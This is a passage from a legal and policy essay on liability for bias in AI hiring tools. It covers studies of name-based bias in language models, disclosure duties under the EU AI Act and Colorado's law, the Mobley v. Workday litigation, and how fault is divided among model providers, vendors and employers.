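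The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, favoured white names. In the 24,024 pairs, it chose only the white applicant 953 times and only the Black applicant 443 times. The gap in interview rates was 2.12 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points in an earlier field experiment on large American employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Most of the later models also favoured women, one by 5.8 points.

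The panel includes only one model from 2023, so it is weak evidence of how models in general behaved then, but it shows that a provider can change the direction of a bias from one model to the next. Title VII protects applicants of every race, so a tool that favours Black names also exposes E to claims. If V switches to a newer version of M's model, its old test results may no longer be useful.

In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) looked for the stage of training that produces these effects. They gave 29 models invented candidates for 177 occupations and explicitly stated each candidate's sex, race and any disability. The table compares human employers in earlier experiments with the models that had gone through the later stages of training, which teach a model to follow instructions and social norms.

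| Otherwise identical candidates | Human employers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Black compared with white | 32% fewer positive responses | 9% more |
| Women compared with men | 4% more | 13% more |
| Disabled compared with non-disabled | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

For ten of the models, the researchers compared versions from before and after the later training. The advantages for women and Black candidates became about five times as large, and the penalty for disabled candidates about two and a half times as large. But the earlier versions also gave little weight to qualifications, and that weight grew by a factor of 3.4 to 4.5. Relative to qualifications, race and sex therefore came to matter only somewhat more, and disability came to matter less.

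The disabled candidates still lost out, and Wang and colleagues found a possible reason in Olmo 3's training data. Its safety examples included 34% fewer that advocated equality for disabled people than for gender, and 40% fewer than for race. The researchers did not retrain a model with more such examples, so they have not shown that the shortage caused the penalty. But Olmo's developer could run that experiment without knowing which employers would use the model. This is the kind of research that Raman and colleagues want providers to do.

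The result of a bias test can depend on how the tester indicates an applicant's group. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) describes earlier work that found little prejudice when a text stated someone's race, but substantial bias when the person wrote in African American English. The bias was strongest in models that developers had fine-tuned with human feedback. M could therefore pass a test that states each applicant's race and still mark down a real applicant for the way she writes.

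A comparison between groups can also miss a problem that affects them all. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared résumés with names to the same résumés without them. One of Google's Gemini models scored a poorly qualified candidate lower whenever the résumé had a name, whether the name was Black, Hispanic or white. An impact ratio would not reveal this penalty if it was the same for each group, yet a candidate's score would depend on whether V's tool removed the names first.

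Each of these tests has limits, but none required inside knowledge of a hiring tool. Gao and colleagues ran theirs on models from eight providers through ordinary commercial services. A provider that already tests its models for many other things would struggle to argue that a hiring test is too burdensome.

### What providers already have to disclose

Neither the EU nor Colorado requires M to run such a test. Both make providers pass information down the chain, under three main provisions.

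| | AI Act, Article 13 | AI Act, Article 53 | Colorado, section 6-1-1702 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who informs whom | V informs E | M informs V | V informs E |
| Start | December 2027 for hiring tools | August 2025 | January 2027 |
| Content most relevant to fairness | Risks to fundamental rights; performance for particular groups "when appropriate" | The model's capabilities and limitations | Known limitations, risks and harmful uses |
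| Training data | Relevant information, when appropriate | Type, origin and how M selected and cleaned it | Categories, as far as V knows them |
| Updates | Changes V planned in advance | M keeps its documents up to date | Notice of significant changes within a reasonable time |
| Trade secrets | No exception in the article itself | Protected | Protected |

Article 13 imposes the most extensive fairness requirements. V's instructions to E must state how accurate the tool is, describe foreseeable circumstances that could put fundamental rights at risk, and explain how people should oversee it. They must also report its performance for the groups on which V intends customers to use it, but only "when appropriate". Reporting this seems appropriate for any hiring tool, but V makes the initial judgment, and the article does not specify which groups or which measure to use.

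Article 53 requires M to give firms like V enough information to understand the model and to meet their own obligations under the Act. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks and acceptable use policy but not bias. Annex XI does include methods for detecting bias in the training data, but it covers documents that M shows to regulators on request. V could argue that it needs the same information to meet its own duty to look for risks to fundamental rights. M could reply that the details are a trade secret, and Article 53 does not resolve that conflict.

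V may be able to obtain more help from M through their contract. In the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, Article 25 requires V and M to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that V needs to comply. This applies even if M releases its model under an open-source licence, although Article 53 exempts most open-source models from the duty to supply documentation. It is unclear how M could reach a written agreement with everyone who downloads its model.

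A separate rule applies when a customer turns a general-purpose product, such as M's chatbot, into a high-risk system. M must then share known limitations and ways the product can fail, and give the customer access for testing. M does not have this duty if it clearly prohibits turning its product into a high-risk system.

The Colorado General Assembly required less information about fairness but more about changes to the tool. V must warn E about known harmful uses, explain how to monitor the tool, and notify E directly of updates likely to affect the tool's results. Such a notice would help if V moved to a newer version of M's model with a different bias. V must also tell E when it withholds information that E needs for its notices to applicants.

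The Colorado duty is weak because it covers only what is "known". A vendor that tests carefully must disclose any gap it finds between men's and women's scores, but a vendor that has never compared them has nothing to report, so the law gives V a reason not to test. In *Bridges*, by contrast, the police broke the law because they had failed to check for bias. Colorado could remove the incentive by requiring each developer to state whether it tested its tool by group, and with what result. Employers could then consider a lack of testing when choosing between vendors.

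### Unusable disclosures and private data

E's hiring manager may not be able to do much with this information. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, notes that the Act covers so many kinds of system that it is hard to write general criteria that are also useful. Schnurr proposes three broad categories of information for every high-risk system, but suggests settling details such as accuracy measures and test data in separate standards for each field, so that customers can compare products. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported or contributed to the project, and providers would benefit from clearer rules. Customers would benefit too, because if every vendor of hiring tools ran the same paired-name test, E could compare their results without understanding how the tools work.

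Schnurr also wants information to pass from deployers back to providers. E might discover that V's tool marks down people who have worked abroad. If E told V, V could add a warning to its instructions for every customer. This would partly make up for what V could not foresee when it sold the tool.

Raman and colleagues concede that disclosure achieves little when people lack the context to understand it or any means of redress, and that it can take more effort than it is worth. This is partly why they do not ask for training data that nobody could interpret. They would also match the duties to each firm's resources, so that a small employer did not have to produce the same reports as a large AI company. Their best reply may be that disclosure is mainly for regulators, not applicants. A list of M's customers means nothing to a rejected applicant, but a regulator with complaints about five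 hiring tools could use it to discover that all five run on the same model.

Privacy is a more serious objection, because a firm cannot measure fairness between groups without knowing who belongs to them. Collecting that information can endanger people, and the authors mention noncitizens and queer people. The authors reply that a firm should collect only what it needs, keep it apart from its other data, and let only auditors and public agencies see it. These limits would protect a gay applicant from a prejudiced manager but do less for an immigrant who fears the government more than the employer. The authors admit that a coercive government could use such data for surveillance.

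The objection applies mainly to E. M and V can run tests with invented applicants, as Gao and colleagues did, without using anyone's personal data. Only E has to ask real applicants about their race or sex to learn how they fared. Where asking is dangerous, a law could rely more on tests by M and V, although this would provide less information about what happens to real people.

### When many employers share a model

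Suppose 1,000 capable people each apply to four employers, and each employer's software wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the four tools make unrelated mistakes, each person has a one in 10,000 chance of being rejected by all four, so probably nobody is shut out. If all four tools run on M's model and make identical mistakes, the same 100 people are rejected by all four employers. Each employer wrongly rejects 100 people in both cases, so an audit of one employer could not reveal which case had occurred.

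Real tools would fall somewhere in between, since vendors write different instructions and employers set different criteria. But the danger grows as more firms build on a few models. Raman and colleagues warn that the same flawed inference about a person could affect their applications to employers, schools and landlords. This is one of their main reasons for wanting providers to disclose whom they supply. An auditor who knew which employers relied on M could look for people whom all of them had rejected, and a regulator could see when a whole field depended on one model.

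This reply is incomplete, because finding out that many employers share a model does not reduce the number who do. A regulator would also need the power to act, for instance by requiring employers to have a person or a different model reassess rejected applications.

A different model might not help. Wang and colleagues point out that discrimination by human employers is concentrated in a minority of firms, which officials can pursue one at a time, whereas they found similar patterns in models from every vendor they tested. Their results suggest that the models are more alike on sex and race than on disability, where some favoured disabled candidates and others penalised them. Gao and colleagues also found large differences between one company's models, with a gap of 3.01 points in a small Llama model and no significant gap in a larger one. An employer that wanted an independent second opinion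 would therefore have to check how much the two models' mistakes overlap.

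## Rules that divide liability between provider and deployer

If an applicant proves that E's screening discriminated against her, someone has to compensate her. The disclosure duties do not determine who, since M, V and E may each have supplied every document the law requires. Section 6-1-1707 of Colorado's new act addresses this question. The EU's AI Act divides duties among the firms but leaves compensation to national law.

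### Colorado's rule, clause by clause

Subsection 1 relies on Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws rather than creating a new kind of claim. A developer or deployer "may be held liable" under those laws if a covered tool materially influenced a consequential decision. As an employer, E was already subject to them. V's position is less certain, because Colorado's employment discrimination law applies mainly to employers, employment agencies and unions, and to anyone who helps them discriminate. A court could read subsection 1 as extending that law to V, or as leaving V liable only where it already was. The act states twice that it creates no new private right of action, which supports the narrower reading. But if developers were hardly ever liable under that reading, the legislature would have had little reason to write rules for dividing fault between them and deployers.

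Subsection 2 requires the court to divide liability between developers and deployers by *relative fault*, meaning each one's share of the blame. If the applicant wins $100,000 and the court finds E 60% at fault and V 40%, E owes $60,000 and V owes $40,000. If V is bankrupt, she can collect its share from E only under *joint and several* liability, which makes each defendant liable for the whole sum. Under subsection 4, existing law determines whether liability is joint and several. Since 1986, Colorado has generally limited each defendant's liability in an injury case to its own share. If courts apply the same rule to discrimination cases, she cannot recover V's $40,000 from E.

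Subsection 3 also protects the applicant by barring V and E from shifting part of the blame to her, for example because she never explained a career break, unless existing law allows it. If she sues only E, the ordinary court rules for adding V to the case still apply.

Under subsection 5, V is liable only to the extent that E used the tool in a manner V "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for", and only if the tool materially influenced the decision. Under subsection 6, E stays liable for its own acts, including a use V never intended, "if the developer of the covered ADMT complied" with its documentation duties ("ADMT" is the act's term for automated decision-making technology). That condition is odd, and the clause does not specify what follows if V failed to comply. E might argue that it bears less responsibility when V sent no documents, which would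 be reasonable, since E can hardly know that a use is unintended if nobody told it.

Subsection 7 restricts *indemnities*, contract promises by one party to bear the other's legal liability. V might want a term requiring E to pay any discrimination damages a court awards against V. The act voids such a term where the damages result from V's own acts or omissions, so V must pay its $40,000 itself. The act makes an exception for a developer that met its documentation duties and whose customer used the tool in an unintended way. V is not liable under the section for such a use anyway, so the exception may matter mainly for the legal costs of proving that the use was unintended.

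The ban does not stop V from passing the cost on to its customers. V may buy insurance against discrimination claims and spread the premium across all of them by raising its price slightly. This is better than an indemnity in one respect, because an insurer can charge V more if nobody has tested the tool, while a small employer that indemnifies V under its standard contract probably cannot.

Under subsections 8 and 9, neither complying with the act nor having used software to make the decision is a defence to a claim under another law. E could therefore lose such a claim even if it sent every notice on time.

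### What counts as relative fault

The act does not define relative fault, and discrimination law offers little guidance. An employer can be liable for disparate impact without doing anything blameworthy, so a court may have to divide fault between two firms after a trial that did not require proof of fault.

The court could look at causation, knowledge, or the ability to fix the problem, and these factors can make different parties liable. Suppose V's tool gives points for unbroken employment, and E raises the cut-off from 60 to 68, which widens the gap between men and women. V created the criterion and could have removed it for every customer, but E widened the gap and was the only party that could see it.

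In practice, a judge will probably use the firms' records to decide each one's share of the fault, because both must keep them for at least three years and there will be little else to compare. V's records must include version identifiers, change logs and the notices it sent to customers. E must keep whatever it reasonably needs to show that it complied. These records should show which version ranked the applicant, what V had warned E about and whether E followed the instructions. If V told E to compare men's and women's pass rates every month and E never did, E is likely to bear most of the fault. V should bear most of it if its own tests had revealed the gap and it left that out of the documentation.

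Complying with process duties cannot defeat a claim, but it can reduce a firm's share of the damages. This gives V a reason to write its documents for a future judge instead of for E. V could list every conceivable risk and demand checks that no warehouse company has the staff to perform. A court would therefore have to consider whether E could realistically have followed the instructions. Otherwise, V could use a user manual to shift its fault to E, which would come close to the indemnity that subsection 7 forbids.

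Relative fault might also correct a weakness in the documentation duty, which covers only limitations V knows about and so rewards a vendor that never tests. Fault is broader than knowledge, so a court could find that a company selling software to rank job applicants was at fault for never comparing men's and women's scores. The act doesn't require courts to take that view, but the attorney general could help by saying in the rules what evidence of fault courts should expect to see.

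### When a customer becomes the provider in Europe

The AI Act puts most duties for a high-risk system on the provider, rather than dividing fault by percentages. Under Article 25, another firm can take over the provider's role in three ways. It can put its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market. It can substantially modify such a system, which in essence means making a change that the original provider did not plan for in its compliance assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Or it can change the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

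If E put its logo on V's tool, E would become the provider even if it didn't change the code, though the two could agree by contract that V would continue to do the work. Rebuilding the scoring method would also make E the provider, and no contract would be needed.

V would then stop being the provider of that particular system, but it would still have to give E the information, technical access and other help E needs to show compliance. M, whose product was not originally high-risk, can avoid both the provider's role and the duty to help by clearly forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

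A firm that breaches a provider's duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but none of this money goes to the applicant. To get compensation, she would have to bring a claim under national discrimination law, normally against the employer. The European Commission proposed a directive on liability for AI in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. The new Product Liability Directive covers products sold from 9 December 2026, including software. It compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, but under its preamble discrimination alone is not a ground for liability. A German or Dutch court could use V's breach of the AI Act as evidence, but no EU rule fixes how much of the damages V should bear.

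### *Mobley v. Workday*

One US case has gone furthest in testing whether an applicant can sue a company like V under federal law. Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says that from 2017 onwards he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring platform and every employer rejected him. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later. In February 2023 he sued Workday but none of the employers.

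In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed part of Mobley's case against Workday to proceed (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024). She rejected Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, because it does not find candidates for employers. But the federal statutes on race, age and disability discrimination define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company can be directly liable as an agent if employers delegate to it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants.

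Workday argued that the word "agent" makes employers liable for what their agents do but does not make the agents themselves liable, citing an appeals court decision that supervisors are not personally liable under these statutes. Lin replied that the decision was meant to protect individuals because they have limited resources and their employers can control them, and that neither reason applied to Workday. She also described a vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Customers unaware of the design would not have discriminated intentionally, so if the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

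That example is persuasive, but it concerns intent, and Lin dismissed Mobley's own claims of intentional discrimination. In a disparate impact claim, the employer can be liable even if it didn't know about the discrimination, so the gap in liability is smaller. Suing the vendor also has a practical advantage, because Mobley would otherwise have needed more than 100 lawsuits, each against an employer that might not have been able to explain the score.

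In the same court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), issued in May, Lin let Mobley invite others to join his age claim. The group covers people aged forty and over who have applied since September 2020. Workday objected that it does not recommend candidates. Lin cited its website, which advertised "AI- and ML-driven job recommendations", and its description of a feature that rates an applicant's match with a job from "strong" to "low". Workday also argued that employers use its features differently. Lin thought the applicants' claims shared the question of whether the system disadvantaged older people, whatever weight each employer gave the results. At this early stage Mobley needed only plausible allegations, and Workday could challenge the group again after the parties had exchanged evidence.

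The case could be very large. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) quotes a Workday filing as saying that 1.1 billion applications "were rejected" using its software in the relevant period, whereas Chang describes them as processed. The difference matters, but either way the figure counts applications, not people, and doesn't measure how many an AI feature scored. In July 2025 Judge Lin extended the case to two features from HiredScore, a company Workday had bought the year before. The court approved a plan for notifying applicants that December, according to Charap and Houri's case summary (2023, since updated).

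### The rulings of 2026

Workday next argued that the federal age discrimination statute lets employees, but not job applicants, claim disparate impact. HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts agree. A 2017 decision by Lin's own court had allowed applicants to bring such claims, but Workday argued that *Loper Bright*, the 2024 ruling against deferring to agencies, had undermined that decision. Lin disagreed in March 2026 because the 2017 decision had not depended on deference. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, a lawyer's reading of the order, concludes that the order changed little.

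The applicants still face a serious risk. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's running log of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The appeals court above her might therefore not consider it until the case is over. If that court sides with the other two, the age claim will fail however strong the evidence, and it is the only claim that other applicants have so far been able to join.

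In June Lin mostly refused to dismiss claims under California law. Workday had argued that the state's law did not protect people outside California who were applying for jobs elsewhere (Insurance Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026). Lin found it enough that Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. The ruling also treats an agent as liable for its own conduct under California law, so Workday's liability does not depend on whether its customers are liable (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). If V were based in California, an applicant could sue it without first establishing a case against E.

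Law360 reports that another ruling that spring allowed Workday to withhold its bias-testing data under attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential. A company that tests its software under its lawyers' direction may therefore be able to learn about a bias without giving applicants the evidence. If Colorado courts took the same approach, a judge dividing fault might see V's warnings to E but not the test results that prompted them. V could presumably waive the privilege when the results were good.

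The latest filings date from 10 November 2026. Mobley and his co-plaintiffs want to represent nationwide classes on race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposes this and wants to break up the existing age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out its arguments:

- Recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could decide only job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.
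- Two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and each customer chooses whether to switch them on.
- For most of those who joined, there is no evidence that any AI feature scored them.
- The applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained none, and gave no opinion on causation.
- Applicants report the same outcomes from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

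The last point is weaker than it sounds, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly report rejections, whichever software the employer used. Finding out whether the features made a difference would require comparing the success rates of older and younger applicants with the features on and off. The lack of age data is more damaging, because nobody can make that comparison without it. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminates or that Workday is in fact its customers' agent.

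### Deciding and supplying a tool

Chang defends Lin's theory without relying on the EEOC, which supported Mobley in 2024 but has since changed course. Title VII does not define "agent", and the Supreme Court has held that judges should give undefined common-law terms in statutes their ordinary common-law meaning. Under common law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on another's behalf and subject to the other's control.

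Control is the difficult element, since an employer cannot inspect or direct Workday's algorithm. Chang argues that the employer still has the right to control the work, even if it never uses that right, because it can switch features off, audit the results, overrule a rejection or cancel the contract. This is partly right, but most business customers can cancel a contract or ignore a supplier's advice, so if those powers were enough to establish control, nearly every supplier would be an agent.

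Chang's theory therefore depends on a further distinction between a vendor that takes part in the decision and one that supplies a tool. A company that sells a spreadsheet is not liable if an employer uses it to filter out everyone over forty, but a company whose software rejects people before any employee sees their applications is exercising the employer's power to decide. Chang treats rejection within minutes as a sign that the vendor is exercising this power. It is some evidence, but an employer's own rule, such as refusing anyone without a driving licence, can also produce an instant rejection.

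Software that only recommends falls between software that decides and software that supplies information. For Chang, its classification depends on whether recruiters actually exercise judgment. Vendor V is effectively deciding if employer E interviews 95% of the people V's tool ranks in the top fifth and almost nobody else, but V is supplying information if E interviews nearly as many from the lower ranks.

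This test is sensible for one employer, but it helps Workday resist a class action. More than 11,500 organisations use its software, and if agency depends on how closely each one's recruiters follow the rankings, Workday can fairly argue that a court would have to examine each organisation separately. Lin answered in 2025 that a biased score puts older applicants at a disadvantage regardless of how much weight it is given. That reasoning works better for proving a disparity than for proving that Workday acted as an agent, and she may have to address the two questions separately in March.

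Chang also argues that liability would not cripple software companies, because staffing agencies and recruiters have lived with it for decades and vendors can use indemnities to share the cost with employers. Chang adds that a federal judge, California's regulators and Mobley's lawyers all arrived at similar definitions of an agent. Chang calls them independent, but they hardly were, because the regulators finished their rule and the lawyers wrote the current complaint after Lin's 2024 ruling.

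Relying on indemnities is a bigger problem in Colorado, where the new act voids them for a firm's own violations of state discrimination law. Federal law has no rule for dividing liability by relative fault instead. In *Northwest Airlines v. Transport Workers Union* (1981), the Supreme Court refused to let an airline that had underpaid women recover part of the cost from the unions that had agreed to the pay scales. V and E could both be liable under Title VII, and only their contract would then determine who finally pays.

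M's position is very different from Workday's. Chang would not hold the publisher of a freely downloadable model liable as an agent, because the publisher has no relationship with the employer. Even if M runs its model on its own servers for V, E has delegated nothing to M and may not know that M exists.

### Three versions of the example

Suppose E hires in Denver and Rotterdam after the AI Act's high-risk duties take effect, and its screening puts women at an unjustified disadvantage.

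| What E does | Who answers under Colorado's section 6-1-1707 | Who owes the main duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Uses V's tool as documented | E and V, by relative fault; M only if it counts as a developer | V as provider, E as deployer |
| Ranks applicants with M's chatbot, which M's policy forbids | E, unless M marketed the chatbot for hiring | Probably E, as both provider and deployer |
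| Modifies M's model for hiring | E, and possibly M | E, as both provider and deployer |

**E uses V's tool as documented.** In Colorado, the main doubt is whether M counts as a developer. It does not if V built M's model into the tool without M's actual knowledge. M knows if V negotiated a contract with it and described the product, but may not know if V signed up on M's website with a credit card. The act divides fault only among developers and deployers, so if M is not a developer, V and E may have to bear M's share even when the bias came from M's training.

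V may also try to avoid liability by relying on its own instructions. Suppose they require E to review every rejected application, and E reviews one in ten. V could argue that it owes nothing because E did not use the tool as documented. The better view is that E still used the tool to rank applicants, which is what V marketed it for, and that the missing reviews affect only the shares of fault. Otherwise V could avoid liability by filling its manual with conditions that E is unlikely to meet in full.

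In Rotterdam, V had to manage the tool's risks and E had to follow the instructions. The applicant would still normally claim compensation from E.

A manager at E pastes 400 applications into M's chatbot and asks it to rank them. M's *acceptable use policy*, the part of its contract that lists what customers may not do, prohibits this. In Colorado, E is liable for the resulting discrimination. M is not liable, provided it never marketed or otherwise offered the chatbot for hiring.

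It is less clear whether E owes the applicants any notice. The act exempts some software that communicates with consumers in ordinary language, on two conditions. An acceptable use policy must prohibit using the software's output in consequential decisions, and the software must not be "contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for such a use. M's policy meets the first condition. If only M's intentions matter for the second, the chatbot is exempt, and E owes applicants no notice, explanation or human review because it broke M's rules. But E is also a person under the act, and it intended to use the chatbot to rank applicants, so the exemption fails if E's intentions count. A court should prefer that reading. It could also find that the exemption never applied, because the chatbot was communicating with E's manager and not with the applicants.

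In Rotterdam, E probably becomes the provider because it changed the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one. It would then have to document the system, manage its risks and certify its compliance without seeing how M trained the model, and M would not have to help. E could object that typing a request does not modify anything, but a regulator would have good reason to reject this, because accepting it would leave no provider responsible for the system's use in recruitment.

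**E modifies M's model.** E trains M's model further on job applications E has received, each labelled by whether E interviewed the applicant. Under Colorado's exclusion for internal use, E remains only a deployer unless it sells the modified model to another warehouse company.

The act also excludes an earlier developer when an unaffiliated customer changes the system's intended use. This exclusion covers M if it sold a model for general office work and E turned it into a hiring tool. If M's documentation listed hiring as an example of what customers could train the model to do, E has not changed the intended use, and M could remain liable for a share. A court might still make that share small, because a model trained on E's past decisions may have learned E's preferences.

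In Rotterdam, E is the provider because it developed a recruitment system and put it into service for itself. It does not become the provider of the underlying model unless it modifies that model very heavily. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model, far more than a warehouse company would buy. M must still provide the documentation that the Act requires for general-purpose models.

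### Selling broadly, promising narrowly

M and V have an incentive to define the intended use narrowly in their contracts while their sales staff promise much more. Colorado's wording limits this because a use needs to fit only one item in the list. If M's policy forbids hiring decisions but its website features a recruiter who halved her screening time, M has marketed that use, and the policy does not change that. The AI Act also limits it, since a provider's sales materials help define a system's intended purpose. *Mobley* suggests that judges will take advertising seriously, since some of the best evidence against Workday came from its own website.

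Vague advertising is harder to deal with. M could promise that its chatbot "handles any paperwork" and never mention job applications. If a court decided that this covered hiring, almost every general-purpose product would count as marketed for every consequential decision, and the limit on developers' liability would have little effect. A fairer test would look for something more specific, such as a hiring template, a sales presentation to personnel managers or a discount for recruitment firms.

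A policy that forbids using the model for hiring also has a commercial cost. M cannot openly license its model to V for a recruitment tool and then claim that it never contracted for recruitment, so it must either give up customers like V or accept some responsibility for them. The policy costs M much less when an employer like E quietly uses the chatbot anyway, because M keeps the subscription fee and E bears the liability.

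Neither law requires M to enforce its policy in order to rely on it. Under Colorado's law, a developer that learns customers are using a covered tool for consequential decisions must give them documentation, but only if that use is consistent with the tool's intended and contracted uses. M could therefore learn that thousands of employers were breaking its rules and still not owe them any documents.

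M also benefits from not investigating under the "actual knowledge" test for components. Elsewhere in the same act, a developer must give notice of updates that it "knows or reasonably should know" will affect a tool's results. The legislature used that stricter standard there but not here, so a court will probably not treat M as knowing what it could easily have found out. A letter from V or a regulator would give M actual knowledge. It is less clear whether an unread log on M's servers showing a million scored résumés would do so.

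## Harm that remains when everyone has followed the process

Suppose M has documented its model, V has disclosed every limitation it knows about, and E has notified its applicants, explained its rejections and offered human review. Women still pass E's screening at 60% of the rate for men. This is *residual harm*, the unfairness that remains after every party has done what its process duties require. Some of it may be lawful, because E can show that its criteria are necessary for the job. But one of the three firms might have been able to prevent much of it cheaply, and had no reason to.

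### Three small causes

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the *problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, later applied the idea to computer systems. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) argues that machine learning has complicated the problem, because different people choose the question, train the model, deploy it and monitor it.

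Suppose an applicant deserves a score of 72. M's model takes off three points for the way she describes a career break, V's formula takes off three more for the break itself, and E sets the cut-off at 68. She scores 66 and fails. She would have passed if M's model had read her description neutrally, if V's formula had ignored the break, or if E had set the cut-off at 65. Each firm could have prevented the rejection, yet each can truthfully say that its choice alone would not have caused it.

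*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) calls this a "nobody's fault" environment. The way engineers divide the work encourages this. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), citing interview research by Widder and Nafus, notes that people who build one component may take responsibility only for that component.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk may arise only when several firms' work interacts, so nobody notices it until someone uses the system. It concludes that assigning responsibility for the whole to one firm is "doctrinally incoherent". That conclusion seems too strong if the purpose is to prevent harm rather than apportion blame. A law can sensibly make one firm pay for harm that others helped cause if that firm can prevent it most cheaply.

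### A useful step that no rule requires

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this idea in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). If the party that can prevent an accident most cheaply has to pay for it, that party will prevent it whenever prevention costs less than the accident.

This example uses invented numbers and puts a price on unfairness for the sake of argument. The expected harm from using the tool is 100. The steps the law requires of the provider reduce that harm by 20, and the steps it requires of the deployer reduce it by 30, which leaves 50. The provider could prevent another 40 by replacing a faulty scoring criterion at a cost of 15, a net gain of 25, but no rule covers this step.

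| Who pays for the remaining harm | V's cost if it does nothing | V's cost if it takes the step | Does V act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because following the process is a full defence | 0 | 15 | No |
| V pays 30% | 15 | 15 + 3 = 18 | No |
| V pays 50% | 25 | 15 + 5 = 20 | Yes |
| E pays all of it and makes no deal with V | 0 | 15 | No |

If V pays a share *s* of the remaining harm, the step saves V 40*s*. V therefore takes the step when 40*s* is greater than 15, i.e. when *s* is above 0.375.

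If E pays for everything, it should be willing to pay V up to 40 to take the step, and V should accept anything over 15. The economist Ronald Coase argued that parties will make such deals when bargaining costs little. Discrimination law in the United States and Europe often comes close to making the employer pay for everything, because an applicant normally claims against the employer. But suppose 100 employers use V's tool and each bears a hundredth of the loss. Each would save 0.4, and V could cover its costs by charging each of them 0.15 more. They will pay only if they can tell that the new version is fairer, and each may hope that the others will pay for a change that V then makes for everyone. Requiring V to report its results by group would help employers judge whether the new version is fairer, but they could still wait for others to pay.

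Liability also works only if people make claims. If V pays for half of the harm assigned to it, it will act only if its share is above 75%. If it pays for less than 37.5%, no share is large enough. Since most people never challenge a decision, how often they make claims may matter more than how a court divides the blame.

A further difficulty arises when both firms need to do more. Suppose V and E could each take a step that costs 12 and prevents 20 of harm. Both steps are worth taking, but each firm will act only if it bears more than 0.6 of the harm. Their shares add up to one, so at least one of them will do nothing. In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), Bengt Holmström proved more generally that if a group divides a joint result among its members and nobody can observe what each one did, no division gives them all enough reason to make an effort.

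One solution is to make the firms pay more in total than the harm they caused, for example by adding a fine to the applicant's damages, so that each faces the full cost of doing nothing. Another is to judge what each firm did as well as the result. The records that process duties require make this easier, because they show some of what Holmström assumed nobody could see.

### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

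Under a duty of reasonable care, each firm is judged by what it did. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that someone is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. V's step costs 15 and prevents 40 in harm, so V would be careless to skip it even though no rule mentions it.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), which SB 26-189 replaced, required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination". Developers owed this duty only for the intended and contracted uses of their systems. The act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact, so it referred to outcomes but relied on existing law to determine which were unlawful.

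The act also listed steps for each party. A firm that completed them and followed any rules from the attorney general gained a *rebuttable presumption* of reasonable care, which meant a court would assume the firm had been careful unless the attorney general proved otherwise. In the model, V would have been protected from liability once it completed its required steps, unless the attorney general could show that a careful vendor would have replaced the faulty criterion.

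Businesses objected that the act demanded too much. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* reports that Governor Jared Polis criticised the act's "complex compliance regime" even as he signed it. Bowen (2026), a lawyer who advises financial firms, reports that the industry complained about broad definitions, overlap with federal law and disclosures it thought impractical. The presumption gave firms only limited protection, since a firm could pay for every assessment and still lose in court.

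The act also had weaknesses for an applicant. She could not enforce it herself, V could withhold trade secrets, and the documents V gave the attorney general were exempt from the state's open records law. A presumption based on completed steps also rewards good paperwork, which may be only symbolic compliance. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), EPIC nevertheless regrets the loss of the act's "important safety and testing requirements". EPIC also complains that individuals cannot sue violators of the new law, but they could not sue under the old one either.

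Besides the duty of care and the assessments, the 2026 replacement dropped three other requirements of the 2024 act. V would have had to tell E how it had tested the tool for discrimination, or admit that it had not. V would also have had to disclose the tool's known and reasonably foreseeable limitations, and E would have had to check every year that the tool was not causing discrimination.

Even before then, M had no specific duties. As introduced, *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required firms like M to explain their models' capabilities, limitations and main design choices to customers who built on those models, but the enacted version omitted this requirement.

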